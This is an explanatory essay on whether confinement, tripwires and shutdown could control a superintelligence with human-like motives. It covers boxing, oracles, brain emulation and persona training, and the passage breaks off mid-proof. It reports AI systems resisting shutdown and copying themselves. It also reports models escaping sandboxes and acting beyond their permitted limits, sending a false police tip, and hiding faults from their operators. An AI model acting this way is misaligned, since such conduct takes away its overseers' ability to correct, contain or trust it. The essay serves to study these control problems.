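# Whether precautions and termination could control a superintelligence with human-like motivations

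## The question and the case for simply switching the machine off

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking, including planning and persuasion. Such a system is still hypothetical, but people have asked how to keep control of one for nearly as long as electronic computers have existed. A common answer is to restrict what the machine can reach and switch it off if it misbehaves. Whether that would work depends partly on what the machine wants. The question here is whether it would work on a machine that wants roughly what people want: to go on existing, to be free, to be liked, and to repay help and injury.

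*Precautions* are measures people take in advance to limit what a system can reach or do, such as isolating it from networks, narrowing its channels of communication and installing automatic cut-offs. *Confinement* is the precaution of letting a system affect the world only through restricted, approved channels, for example by allowing it only to answer typed questions. *Shutdown* means stopping a system from running, whether or not anyone can restart it. *Termination* means permanent shutdown, including the deletion of stored copies. To an engineer, the difference between shutdown and termination is whether a backup is kept, but to a machine that wanted to live, shutdown would be more like an anaesthetic and termination more like an execution.

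Philosophers also distinguish *final value*, which a thing has when someone wants it for its own sake, from *instrumental value*, which it has when someone wants it as a means to something else. Most people want money instrumentally and the company of their friends for its own sake. Survival can have either kind. A machine that cared only about proving theorems might want to keep running because it can't prove any while it is off, whereas a person usually wants to stay alive even with no work left to do.

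### From Turing's power switch to Bostrom's two kinds of control

Alan Turing briefly mentioned the off switch in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk that the BBC broadcast on its Third Programme on 15 May 1951. He asked where people would stand if a machine came to think better than they do. They might keep it subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", he said, but they would still feel humbled as a species. He did not argue that the switch would work, because his subject at that point was human pride. He also declined to reassure listeners that some human trait, such as susceptibility to sex appeal, must lie beyond any machine. He only hoped that nobody would put great effort into copying distinctively human traits unrelated to intellect. His example was the shape of the body, so the remark applies to human motives only by extension.

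In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a cleverer successor. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever had to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote in full in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*. The writer James Barrat, in a passage on Gizmodo, complains that people who quote Good almost always leave this condition out. It matters because people would learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, which helps only if it is already willing to help. Good also thought that man would probably build the machine "in his own image", and most people would not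 consider docility a leading human trait.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted proposals of this kind into two classes. Capability control limits what a system can do. It includes confinement, deliberate limits on the system's intelligence or information, tripwires that halt it at signs of danger, and incentives that reward good behaviour. Motivation selection shapes what a system wants, for example by giving it rules or modest aims, or by making a mind with decent motives smarter. Turing's power switch is a form of capability control, and Good's docility is a form of motivation selection. Bostrom treated capability control as a supplement, useful mainly while people get the motives right. The two classes are not fully separate, because a threat of termination counts as capability control but can work only if the machine cares whether it survives.

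### The optimist's case

Many well-informed people have found such precautions needlessly elaborate. In June 2016 an interviewer in Stockholm asked Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, about warnings from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. According to Business Insider's *Eric Schmidt dismissed the AI fears raised by Stephen Hawking*, he replied that if computers became clever enough to want to destroy people, people would notice and "start turning off the computers". He then described how the AI could respond by relocating to other machines while humans unplugged them one after another, in a "mad race to the last computer". He called this scenario a movie and said the present state of the earth did not support it.

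In *Apocalypse A.I.*, Michael Shermer (2017) listed five conditions, taken from the roboticist Alan Winfield, that must all hold for disaster to occur: people build a human-equivalent AI; it comes to understand fully how it works; it improves itself into a superintelligence; it starts to consume resources, by accident or from malice; and people fail to unplug it. If the conditions were independent and each had an even chance, the probability of disaster would be about 3 per cent. Shermer added that AI had developed more slowly than predicted, which left time to build in checks at each stage. He also cited the psychologist Steven Pinker, who argued that stories of robot rebellion project an "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and the science writer Michael Chorost, who argued that an AI which wants anything can be punished.

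The argument from slow progress has held up least well. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) describes an incident in which AI agents escaped their intended controls and worked together to compromise the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Pinker's point is fair against anyone who assumes that a clever machine must crave power. It is much weaker against a machine that is assumed to have human-like motives, since some people do crave power and most of the others still don't want to die. The conditions in the chain are also not independent. A machine that has met the first three is a superintelligence, and the chance that people fail to unplug a superintelligence may be very different from the chance that they fail to unplug an ordinary computer.

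Still, the optimists have a point, because computers need electricity and people supply it. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that a local cut-off is probably trivial to make: "You literally unplug a cable." He called doing the same worldwide almost impossible, but he thought local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far. People also choose the building, the wiring and the network connections before the machine first runs.

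Schmidt has continued to support unplugging, but he has become less relaxed about it. In a 2016 talk quoted in the forum post *Eric Schmidt on recursive self-improvement*, he said of fast-rising machine intelligence, "We're going to unplug them all." Confino (2024), in *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve*, reports him saying that once a system can improve itself, people should think seriously about unplugging it, and that somebody had better have a hand on the plug. This advice to prepare, unlike his earlier prediction, concedes that unplugging may not happen by itself. By April 2025, in City AM's *Former Google CEO warns AI may soon ignore human control*, he was saying that computers "don't have to listen to us anymore".

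Politicians have since taken up the idea. President Trump, whom Scribner quotes, has said that people will "always have something to stop them". In July 2026, US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Lieu's office, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or stop them, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends.

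### Four premises

Stripped of its examples, the optimist's case is an argument with four premises:

1. People notice the danger in time.
2. They decide to act.
3. The shutdown reaches the whole system.
4. The system does not prevent the shutdown, or cannot.

The machine will stop if all four premises hold, but it may not if any one of them fails. The arithmetic Shermer used against the pessimists therefore also weakens his own argument. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of each premise, and treats them as independent, should be only about 66 per cent sure of the conclusion.

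None of these four premises is safe to assume, even for a machine with no wishes. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that American officials could not swiftly and lawfully cut the power to an escaped system, and Vermeer told Hall that the costs of stopping give companies reasons not to use a switch they have. A superintelligence that wanted to stay on could undermine all four premises at once. Without tampering with the switch, it could hide signs of danger, persuade its operators not to act or make itself too useful to lose, and place copies of itself elsewhere.

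### An android that wants to improve itself

In *Why We Should Defer the Creation of Autonomous, Human-Level Forms of AI*, the historian Michael Bess offers a scenario for testing the premises. Engineers build an android with human-level intelligence and "human-like motivations". Very soon it asks how it could extend its abilities. Bess stresses that this is ordinary, since people do the same when they take up exercise or go back to college. The android studies its body and software, finds several dozen things to upgrade, and upgrades them. Now smarter, it asks the question again. The third round takes about half as long as the first. Within weeks the machine is unrecognisable and is remaking itself every few hours.

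The person with a hand on the plug would see a machine improving itself as its makers designed it to, without attacking or threatening anyone. They would also have little time to notice a problem. If the rounds of improvement kept shrinking at the pace of the first three, each would last about 0.7 times as long as the one before, and any number of them would fit into roughly three and a half times the length of the first. A first round of one week would leave 24 days for the whole transformation. Real upgrades would probably hit delays that the scenario leaves out, such as waiting for parts and testing them, so this figure is an illustration rather than a forecast. Every round also makes the android more valuable, so more would be lost by stopping it even as the reasons to stop it grow. Reach looks like the easiest premise to satisfy, since the android starts as one body in one place, but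 it stays easy only as long as the android does not copy itself to other machines, which Schmidt had dismissed as cinema.

Bess considers three safeguards that futurists have proposed: failsafe programs that allow people to shut the machine down, a morality that engineers build in irreversibly, and rules like Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. Asimov's laws forbid a robot to harm people, require it to obey them unless obedience would harm someone, and let it protect its own existence only when the other two laws permit. Bess argues that people could control a machine that lacked real autonomy, but it would be of limited use, while a machine with real autonomy would sooner or later bypass the failsafes, revise its moral code and reinterpret the laws. Because nobody can be certain that such a being would be harmless, he concludes that people should put off building one indefinitely.

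Autonomy and high intelligence make it likely that the android *could* get round a failsafe, but the dilemma does not establish that it *would*. That depends on whether it has a reason to. Many autonomous adults could rob their employers but never seriously consider it. Bess himself describes intelligence as finding ways to make the world do "what you want it to do", which leaves open what the android wants.

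### Familiar, but unwilling

Human-likeness at first supports the optimist's case. Bess contrasts his android with robots whose minds are nothing like ours, which might cherish people, ignore them as people ignore the microbes in their gut, or mine their bodies for trace elements. Nobody could tell which until the machines existed. A human-like mind narrows the range of possible behaviour, and people have long experience of pride, loneliness, gratitude and spite, and some skill at reading them. A machine with such motives might care about its makers and want them to think well of it. It might keep a promise because it had given its word. It would also have something to lose, which is Chorost's point about punishment, so people could bargain with it.

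But people do not usually consent to confinement or death. Asimov put self-protection last among his laws, while most people rank it much higher. Many thinkers expect almost any capable machine to guard its off switch for instrumental reasons, whatever its goals. A human-like machine would have a further reason, since it would value its survival and freedom for their own sake. The theorem-prover could accept shutdown calmly once it had no theorems left, but operators could not count on the android to do the same, and it might also resent them for keeping the switch within reach. Its familiar psychology gives operators a way to influence it, but the fear that makes a threat of termination effective also gives the machine a motive to make sure they can't terminate it.

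People do not always resist death or confinement. Soldiers and parents sometimes accept death for others, and people submit to quarantine when they see the reason for it. "Human-like motivations" could describe a machine with a nurse's sympathy and little dread of its own end, or one with the pride of a deposed king, and the two would behave very differently in confinement.

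## What human-like motivation would mean in a machine

A machine could resemble people in its concepts, its drives or its overall pattern of behaviour, and any of these resemblances could hold without the others. For example, a swindler can understand honesty without wanting to be honest, and an actor can weep convincingly at a stage funeral without feeling grief.

### Concepts, drives and behaviour

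In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith used "human-like" mainly to describe an AI's concepts. An AI that wanted only paperclips would count as human-like as long as it meant the same thing by "paperclip" as people do, even though no real person has such a goal. Drives matter more than concepts to whether an AI can be switched off, so *human-like motivation* here means wants and aversions like those of people.

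Carlsmith argues that safety depends mostly on whether an AI system as a whole behaves in ways that depart catastrophically from what a person would do, in situations it actually meets. He thinks it proves little that an AI's conduct comes from a tangle of odd internal mechanisms, because human conduct does too. He compares this with software that recognises cats in photographs. Specially altered pictures can fool the software when they wouldn't fool a person, so it evidently doesn't recognise cats the way people do. It still gets most ordinary photographs right, including many unlike the ones it learned from.

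His other example is an AI that cares about "schmonesty", an invented concept that matches honesty in every case the AI's trainers looked at but differs in some others. Such an AI is dangerous only if the two concepts differ in cases where lying would help it gain power. Honest people also disagree about some far-fetched cases without losing their friends' trust.

This seems right about what ultimately matters, but it leaves the operators of a superintelligence with a practical problem. They most need to know what the machine would do if it could disable the switch and knew that it could, but nobody can safely stage that situation to find out. They have to predict the behaviour from less dangerous cases, which requires some idea of what motivates the machine. Carlsmith accepts that alien motives would make the prediction harder.

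### Copying a brain

The most literal way to get a human-like mind is to copy one with a *brain emulation*, a computer model that reproduces a particular human brain closely enough to think and want as that person does. In a 2008 roadmap, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom divided the work into scanning a brain in enough detail, turning the scan into a working model, and finding enough computing power to run it. They put the chance of success by 2064 at about 50 per cent, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), though the date depends heavily on which features of the brain a model has to include. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. They don't address whether a copy would keep the original's personality, which is what an operator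 able to shut it down would most want to know.

If scanning a person's brain produced a working copy of their mind, the copy would inherit everything from the original, including concepts, habits, friendships, grudges and any fear of dying. Choosing whom to scan would then be the main form of motivation selection. This method would be imperfect because the copy would wake up without a body, in a computer that other people could pause, and nobody has seen how even the most even-tempered volunteer behaves in that position.

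An emulation would not be a superintelligence at first. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, a piece about the economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, suggests that emulations might still become very powerful because they could think much faster than people on faster hardware and might be copied repeatedly. But thinking faster does not necessarily mean thinking better. Someone would probably have to alter the copy to make it far better than the best humans at planning and persuasion, and each alteration would weaken the case for expecting it to want what the original wanted. The same doubt would apply to Bess's android, which rebuilt itself until nobody recognised it.

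### Writing the drives by hand

*Brain-like AI* is a hypothetical AI that learns by the same principles as the human brain, with innate drives chosen by its programmers. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at Astera, has worked on it for years. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he treats the brain as a system that learns from rewards. Evolution determined what counts as a reward for people, such as eating when hungry, while programmers would write the code that defines a machine's rewards.

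The designers would write the machine's drives, which would shape its adult desires only indirectly. On Byrnes's account, a desire forms when an idea is in a person's mind just before a reward arrives, so that the idea comes to seem good in itself. People come to want things as different as world peace and a nap this way. The same drives could therefore produce different desires in a machine that never had a human body or childhood.

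In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes traces much of human social feeling to a single proposed circuit deep in the brain. Its effect depends on whether a person sees someone else as a friend or an enemy, and on whether that someone is thinking about them. With two people, Ann and Ben, this gives four drives in Ann:

| | Ben is thinking about something else | Ben is thinking about Ann |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann sees Ben as a friend** | *Sympathy*: his pleasure pleases her and his suffering distresses her | *Approval*: his good opinion of her pleases her and his bad opinion hurts |
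| **Ann sees Ben as an enemy** | *Schadenfreude*: his suffering pleases her and his happiness annoys her | *Provocation*: she enjoys picking fights with him |

Byrnes would leave out schadenfreude and provocation, most simply by making the machine always count people as friends. He thinks it would still stand up to bullies, because sympathy for their victims, together with ordinary planning, would give it enough reason to stop them. But he worries that removing a major emotion could disrupt the circuit, which may work partly by briefly simulating what another person feels. A machine might therefore need a trace of spite, perhaps only during training.

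He would also rather not copy bloodlust, teenage angst or status-seeking. Status-seeking may be hard to avoid, since he thinks it grows largely out of the approval drive. He wants to keep that drive because sympathy alone could go badly wrong. A powerful machine that cared only about how people feel might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. In people, the wish for approval develops into pride in being honest and helpful and in respecting what others want, and this pride holds such impulses back.

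Neither drive would arise on its own. In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes disputes another researcher Beren Millidge's view that empathy arises naturally in systems that learn what is rewarding. Without added social drives, the brain-like AI Byrnes imagines is a "ruthless sociopath". But designers who have to add drives can also choose which to leave out, and none of the four drives is a fear of death. In theory, they could build a machine with the nurse's sympathy and little fear of death, although it might still guard its off switch for instrumental reasons.

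### Learning from what people wrote

The third route is the only one that has produced working systems. A *language model* is a program that learns to predict the next piece of text from an enormous body of writing, most of it by people. In an example from *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he has been quietly pursuing it himself. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to keep track of what both of them want. By training on many such texts, it learns to simulate many characters, and its developers then train it further to bring out and refine one of them, a helpful assistant. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says in a short summary titled *persona selection model* that a user is talking "not to the AI itself but to a character".

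Some of the evidence for this account comes from an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code in answer to simple programming requests. The model began to express wishes to harm people or take over the world. Marks and colleagues explain that a malicious person might plant flaws in code unasked, so the training made the character more malicious in general. The same training did not have this effect when the requests openly asked for insecure code, because the model was then just following instructions.

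This route carries over the whole range of motives that people have written about, including those of fictional machines such as HAL 9000. Marks and colleagues point out that comfort with being turned off is rare in fiction. They also warn that if the character believes people have mistreated it, the model may portray it as resentful, and the resulting system might sabotage its developer. This could happen whether or not the machine feels anything. Training the character to deny that it deserves any consideration might backfire, since the model could infer that the character is lying under pressure. Marks and colleagues would rather treat the character decently and add stories to the training data about AIs that are at ease with their situation.

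They are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the assistant character explains. On a rival view, the underlying model has alien aims and merely plays the assistant. One of their experiments shows how hard it is to tell which view is right. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in which a user tosses a coin to choose between a harmless probability puzzle (heads) and a request for help poisoning a city's water (tails), and had the model continue the user's words. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across fifty versions of the test, a version of the model from before its assistant training usually split about evenly between the two. The assistant's preferences had therefore affected text that was meant to be the user's. This counts against treating the character as a neatly separate part of the model, but it hardly suggests alien aims, since most people would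 also prefer the puzzle.

### Would a machine really want what people want?

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the computer scientist LeCun and the neuroscientist Zador argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in primate history. On their view, intelligence is a means of reaching goals and doesn't supply any, and the survival instinct came from natural selection, which no AI has been through. They add that intelligent animals vary in how much they seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight over mates, which suggests that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

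Like Pinker's point about alpha males, this argument is weaker for a machine that gets its motives from people. Natural selection shaped the brain that an emulation would copy, and it shaped the people whose writing language models learn from. The argument fits brain-like AI best, because programmers could choose to leave out a survival instinct. LeCun and Zador's further conclusion, that robots will stay under human command even in the worst case, does not follow. People can lose control of a machine without a survival instinct, for instance if it resists shutdown to finish a job.

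Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also doubt that machines will have human drives, but they are far more frightened. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they reject the claim that AIs will resent hard work without pay and turn on humanity, even though it would help their case. They argue that a machine can be highly intelligent without the tangle of circuitry that produces vengefulness or a sense of fairness in people. When the computer Deep Blue gave up a pawn against the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1996, he called it "a wonderful and extremely human move". Deep Blue had no passion for chess and had found the move by searching through possible continuations. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to be a new kind of entity that is indifferent to people and kills them as a side effect of pursuing something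 else.

They object to assuming human emotions without a reason, so their objection does not apply to a machine deliberately built to have them. It is a more serious challenge to the idea that language models are already on the way to having such emotions. As Carlsmith reconstructs their book's argument, training leaves an AI with a jumble of strange drives that happened to earn high scores. The world such an AI would most like is worthless by human standards, and a superintelligence could take over and create it.

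Carlsmith thinks the claim about strange drives may be true, but gives reasons to doubt it. Natural selection could not aim people directly at reproductive success, because early humans had no such concept. But language models learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before developers start to shape their behavior, so those concepts could become motives. He also notes that models have deceived people, hidden their abilities, tried to copy themselves elsewhere and resisted shutdown, but mostly for reasons a person can follow, such as trying to be helpful or harmless, to finish a task, or perhaps just to keep power or survive. He had not seen an especially worrying case of a model going rogue for a really strange goal, though he warned that this could change fast. He also said that some records of models reasoning about deception gave him a creepy sense of an alien mind.

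He also complains that pessimists always count bad behaviour as evidence but never good behaviour. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay replies that a system that cared only about its reward would also behave well for as long as it could not escape control. This makes it hard to learn a machine's motives while it is confined, even if those motives are human-like, since ordinary prisoners also behave better when a guard is watching.

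The evidence favours the view that current models have motives people can recognise, but this evidence is weaker for a superintelligence. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia and resentment, but they also say that much heavier post-training could produce aims that don't belong to any character. Although Carlsmith disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares, he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on machines that are smarter than people and have strange drives to turn down chances to gain power.

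### What each motive would do to control

Suppose a superintelligence did have human drives. Six of them bear directly on whether people could confine it and switch it off.

| Motive | Effect on confinement | Effect on shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| **Fear of death** | Harder, because a machine that stays within reach is easier to kill | Harder, though less so if it trusts people to restart it |
| **Dislike of captivity** | Harder, probably more so as time passes | Uncertain: a miserable captive may resist less, or may fear never getting out |
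| **Resentment** | Harder, because escape would also settle a score | Harder, even when resistance gains it nothing else |
| **Loyalty** | Easier if it is loyal to its operators, harder if it is loyal to someone outside | Easier if its operators ask, harder if others depend on it |
| **Sympathy** | Easier if it sees that confinement protects people, harder if people outside need help | Easier if staying on would hurt people, harder if stopping would |
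| **Wish for approval** | Easier while people praise compliance | Easier if it wants people to think well of it afterwards, harder if shutdown feels like rejection |

Fear of death and resentment are the only two motivations that count against control in both columns. Operators can do the most about resentment, since it depends on how they treat the machine. But most people would resent being confined, and a machine with human feelings might not accept precaution as a justification from people who had never been confined themselves.

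How much the fear of death matters would depend on what the machine counted as dying. If the operators delete the running machine and keep a backup from the day before, it might regard that as losing a day, or as dying and being replaced by a twin. People disagree when philosophers ask them about such cases, so the operators could not safely assume that a backup would reassure the machine.

Sympathy looks like the most useful of the six, but it can fail. Byrnes lists several ways people stop feeling it: they don't pay attention to the sufferer, don't see the sufferer as a person, think of the sufferer as an enemy or as unimportant, or persuade themselves that everything is fine. People are often motivated to do one of these things because other people's pain is unpleasant to watch. A prisoner has an extra reason to see the guards as enemies. A brain-like AI set to always count people as friends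 could still lose sympathy in the other ways. An emulation would have no such setting unless someone found the right part of the brain and changed it.

The wish for approval has a different weakness. Byrnes thinks a learning system would find it easier to seem honest than to be honest, because it observes how people react to it. A machine that badly wanted its operators' good opinion would therefore have a motive to hide the faults that would make them switch it off. It might cooperate sincerely in most things and still leave them poorly informed about those faults. It is harder to say whether sympathy or the wish for approval would last once the machine no longer needed anyone.

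None of the six amounts to being *corrigible*, which means disposed to accept correction, changes to one's goals and shutdown by the people responsible. Humans are mostly not corrigible. Carlsmith observes that they generally resist death and brainwashing, yet are not, at least at present, trying to kill everyone. A machine with human-like motivations might likewise resist shutdown without wanting people dead, but its operators could still lose control of it. Even if it wanted only to be left alive, it could hide a copy of itself where nobody could reach it, and people's safety would then depend on its motives. The comparison with humans also makes the machine look safer than it should, because hardly any human has ever been able to kill everyone.

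## Confinement and what it assumes about the mind confined

Confinement is meant to prevent a superintelligence from doing much harm, whatever it wants, as a locked cell does with most people. Stuart Armstrong draws this comparison in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*. People control a dangerous human with solitary confinement, and he says the obvious first step with a dangerous machine is likewise to restrict its means of affecting the world. Every such restriction relies on the machine being unable to do certain things, and most also rely implicitly on there being things it doesn't want to do.

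### Walls, channels, questions and tripwires

Armstrong's box is a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, containing inert gas or a vacuum. The machine has no limbs and ideally little control over anything with moving parts, which might help it build things. Its developers could bury the cage in a concrete bunker and surround it with high explosives that a willing gatekeeper could set off. Armstrong prefers crude barriers to sophisticated ones because a machine without limbs might hack an advanced electronic lock but could not break down a wall.

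Isolation is attractive because it doesn't depend on the system's motives. A perfect barrier would contain the system whatever it wanted. But isolation does depend on the builders knowing every way out and actually closing it. Ordinary mistakes can defeat it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during tests because a set-up error had connected them to the internet, although their instructions described a simulation without internet access.

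A perfectly isolated machine is also useless, so its operators need a channel to communicate with it. If it may answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", each answer carries at most about 1.6 bits of information, and Armstrong expects that talking anyone into anything would take much longer at that rate. If the operators also want probabilities to three figures, each answer has about a thousand possible values and can carry about six times as much information. Even with the three simple answers, a series of twenty can form about 3.5 billion different sequences. A narrow channel therefore slows manipulation, but it protects people only if the machine can't carry a plan across many answers.

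To prevent such plans, Armstrong would reset the machine after each run. If a machine with human-like motives saw losing a day's memories as a kind of death, it would have a new grievance after every question. Armstrong has less confidence in limiting the information the machine receives, because he argues that a superintelligence could deduce a great deal from any question and the people asking would not know how much they had revealed.

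The next restriction is to let the machine act on the world only by answering questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, call such a system an Oracle AI. Armstrong thinks an oracle would be much easier to make safe than a machine that acts on its own. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want a free-acting machine to have their own values, but they could all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately.

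It is hard to know whether the machine's answers are accurate. Armstrong suggests asking only questions that people could solve themselves, given enough time, and checking a random sample after the machine has answered, so that it can't tell which answers people will test. If a thousand checked answers are all true, the testers can be fairly confident that fewer than about three in a thousand of the rest are false. But a machine that waited and lied only once in a million answers would pass the same check 99.9 per cent of the time. The method also excludes questions that people could never answer themselves, and answers to those are the main reason to want a superintelligence.

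Another of his checks is to ask several oracles the same question without letting them communicate. A lie works only if they all tell the same one, which is unlikely if their motives differ and none knows what the others want. Human-like motives would weaken this check. Two human captives in separate cells can each guess that the other wants to get out, so they might settle on the same lie.

Automatic cut-offs, or tripwires, stop the machine when it does something forbidden. Operators might leave something tempting, such as extra computing power, where the machine must not touch it. Armstrong considers this useful early in development but nearly worthless against a superintelligence, because a machine cleverer than its testers would recognise the test. Tripwires work only if dangerous behaviour begins with a small visible act, and the machine commits that act before working out where the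 wire is. Human-like motives could help here, since people often give in to temptations they know they should resist, and an angry or lonely machine might trip a wire that a calm one would avoid. But the operators would then be relying on a superintelligence to act on emotion before it had made a plan.

### How current systems treat restrictions

Today's models offer some evidence about whether a capable system stays within the limits people set. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including US government agencies' sites. The company judged that the known cases had minimal real-world impact. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), most were forms of what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which a model that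 could not complete a task as given worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case a model sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved killing, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them more than two months later. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

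Anthropic published better figures in November, after testing its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for running software. Mythos 5.2 used resources from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, against 3.3 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 39 per cent for the older Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Since the sandbox was weak by design, the improvement presumably came from a change in the models' tendencies rather than from stronger confinement. Compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 also more often produced text expressing suspicion that it was in a test, which makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

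A system intent on finishing a job has a reason to escape any confinement that gets in the way, even if it has no wish for freedom. A human-like superintelligence could have the same reason, and might also hate being confined.

### A prisoner with slow keepers

The best-known argument against confinement depends on the confined mind hating its confinement. The engineer Eric Drexler thought that people could keep superhuman machines behind rules or physical barriers and examine their results safely. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge replied by asking readers to imagine themselves confined to their own house, with only limited data access to masters outside who think a million times more slowly than they do. Vinge had little doubt that, over years of subjective time, a prisoner in that position could come up with "helpful advice" that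 would incidentally set them free.

At this ratio, a year for the prisoner is about half a minute for the keepers. If a keeper takes ten seconds to read a message, the prisoner has nearly four months to think about the next one. A keeper who goes home for the night returns after more than a thousand years of the prisoner's time. Even a remark that seems casual could therefore have months or centuries of thought behind it.

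Vinge gave his prisoner only greater speed, which he called "weak superhumanity" and contrasted with a mind of a higher kind. He pointed out that running a dog's mind very fast would hardly produce human insight, even after a thousand years of a dog's life. The example also somewhat weakens his case that the prisoner would escape. Extra time to think doesn't bring extra evidence, and the prisoner would learn how the keepers react only as fast as they reacted. Someone who had exchanged forty messages with a guard would have only forty replies to study, even over centuries. That might well be enough, since human prisoners have talked their way out with far less time to prepare, but it makes escape a strong possibility rather than a certainty.

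Vinge also expected his fast thinker to "burn out" within a few weeks of outside time, as a human might. Armstrong answers that the people running such a mind could save a copy when it was most energetic and reload it whenever it tired. This would keep the mind productive, but also fresh for planning an escape.

Vinge's thought experiment assumes without argument that the prisoner wants to leave, so it is incomplete as an argument about machines in general. Vinge asks the reader to "imagine yourself" confined, and almost any reader would hate to be locked up by slow-witted masters. Thinking a million times faster does not create the wish to leave. A machine that cared only about theorems might spend the whole time on them, and if it did try to get out, it would be to prove more.

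A human-like machine would dislike captivity by assumption, but a story that gives it this human motive has to give it the others too. If it believed that its confinement protected millions of people, it might accept it, at least for a while, as people do in quarantine. It might also stay because it was fond of its keepers or had given them its word. But it would be alone for what felt like centuries between visits, and nobody knows how much of its patience or affection would remain after that. The keepers could avoid this by pausing the machine between conversations, though it might resent being paused if it feared never waking again.

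### The price of a useful answer

The philosopher David Chalmers reached a similar conclusion without relying on speed. In *The Singularity* (2010), he considered building advanced AI inside a simulated world, where people could study its behaviour before deciding whether to let it affect the real one. He called the ideal version "leakproof" and argued that it was impossible, or at least pointless. A system is useful or interesting to people only if they can at least observe it, and observing it lets out information that changes what they know and may do. A system that understood its observers well enough could also get them to release it, for instance by describing the diseases it could cure in the coming months.

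So people would have to stop information from getting in as well as out. Chalmers advises builders not to talk to the system, not to give it information about themselves, and to minimise any hint that somebody designed its world. These conditions are especially hard to meet for a human-like mind. A brain emulation would arrive with a lifetime's knowledge of people, and a language model learns from human writing, which Chalmers says is enough to model much of human psychology. Only a brain-like AI could start out ignorant of people, and its designers would then have to give it sympathy for beings it had never met. Chalmers thinks that machines derived from humans might be less risky, because people would share their basic values and understand their faults, but such machines would understand people's faults equally well.

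He concludes that a superintelligence will almost certainly escape from a virtual world "if it wants to escape". He assumes throughout that AI systems have goals and desires, and he admits that this may be a kind of anthropomorphism. He still recommends confinement for earlier and weaker systems, where it might give people time to watch them safely.

Confining a superintelligence involves a trade-off between safety and usefulness. Letting the machine say more makes it more useful but also gives it more ways to influence people. Vinge saw the same trade-off in rules built into a machine's mind, such as Asimov's laws. He thought rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able, so competition would favour more dangerous machines.

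How much confinement limits a superintelligence's usefulness depends on what it is asked to do. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's new models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, writing it in a form that a computer can check line by line. Mathematicians can accept such a proof without trusting whoever produced it. A new drug is harder to check safely because someone eventually has to take it. Armstrong warns of brilliant technology with hidden "poison pills", and an engineer who could find all of them might not have needed the machine's help. Operators could confine a superintelligence fairly safely if they asked it only for things they could check, but they would have to give up many of the uses that made it worth building.

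### What the undecidability proof rules out

It would help if a program could inspect the machine and predict whether running it would do harm. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, proved that no program can do this for every possible program. Their proof builds on Turing's result about the halting problem, that no program can correctly tell in every case whether a given program will eventually finish or run for ever. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a second program that ran the checker on its own code and then did the opposite of what the checker predicted.

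The argument about harm goes as follows:

1. Suppose that a program called Harm always finishes and always answers correctly. Given any program R and any input D, it reports whether running R on D would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation and then, if T ever finishes, carries out some act that harms people.
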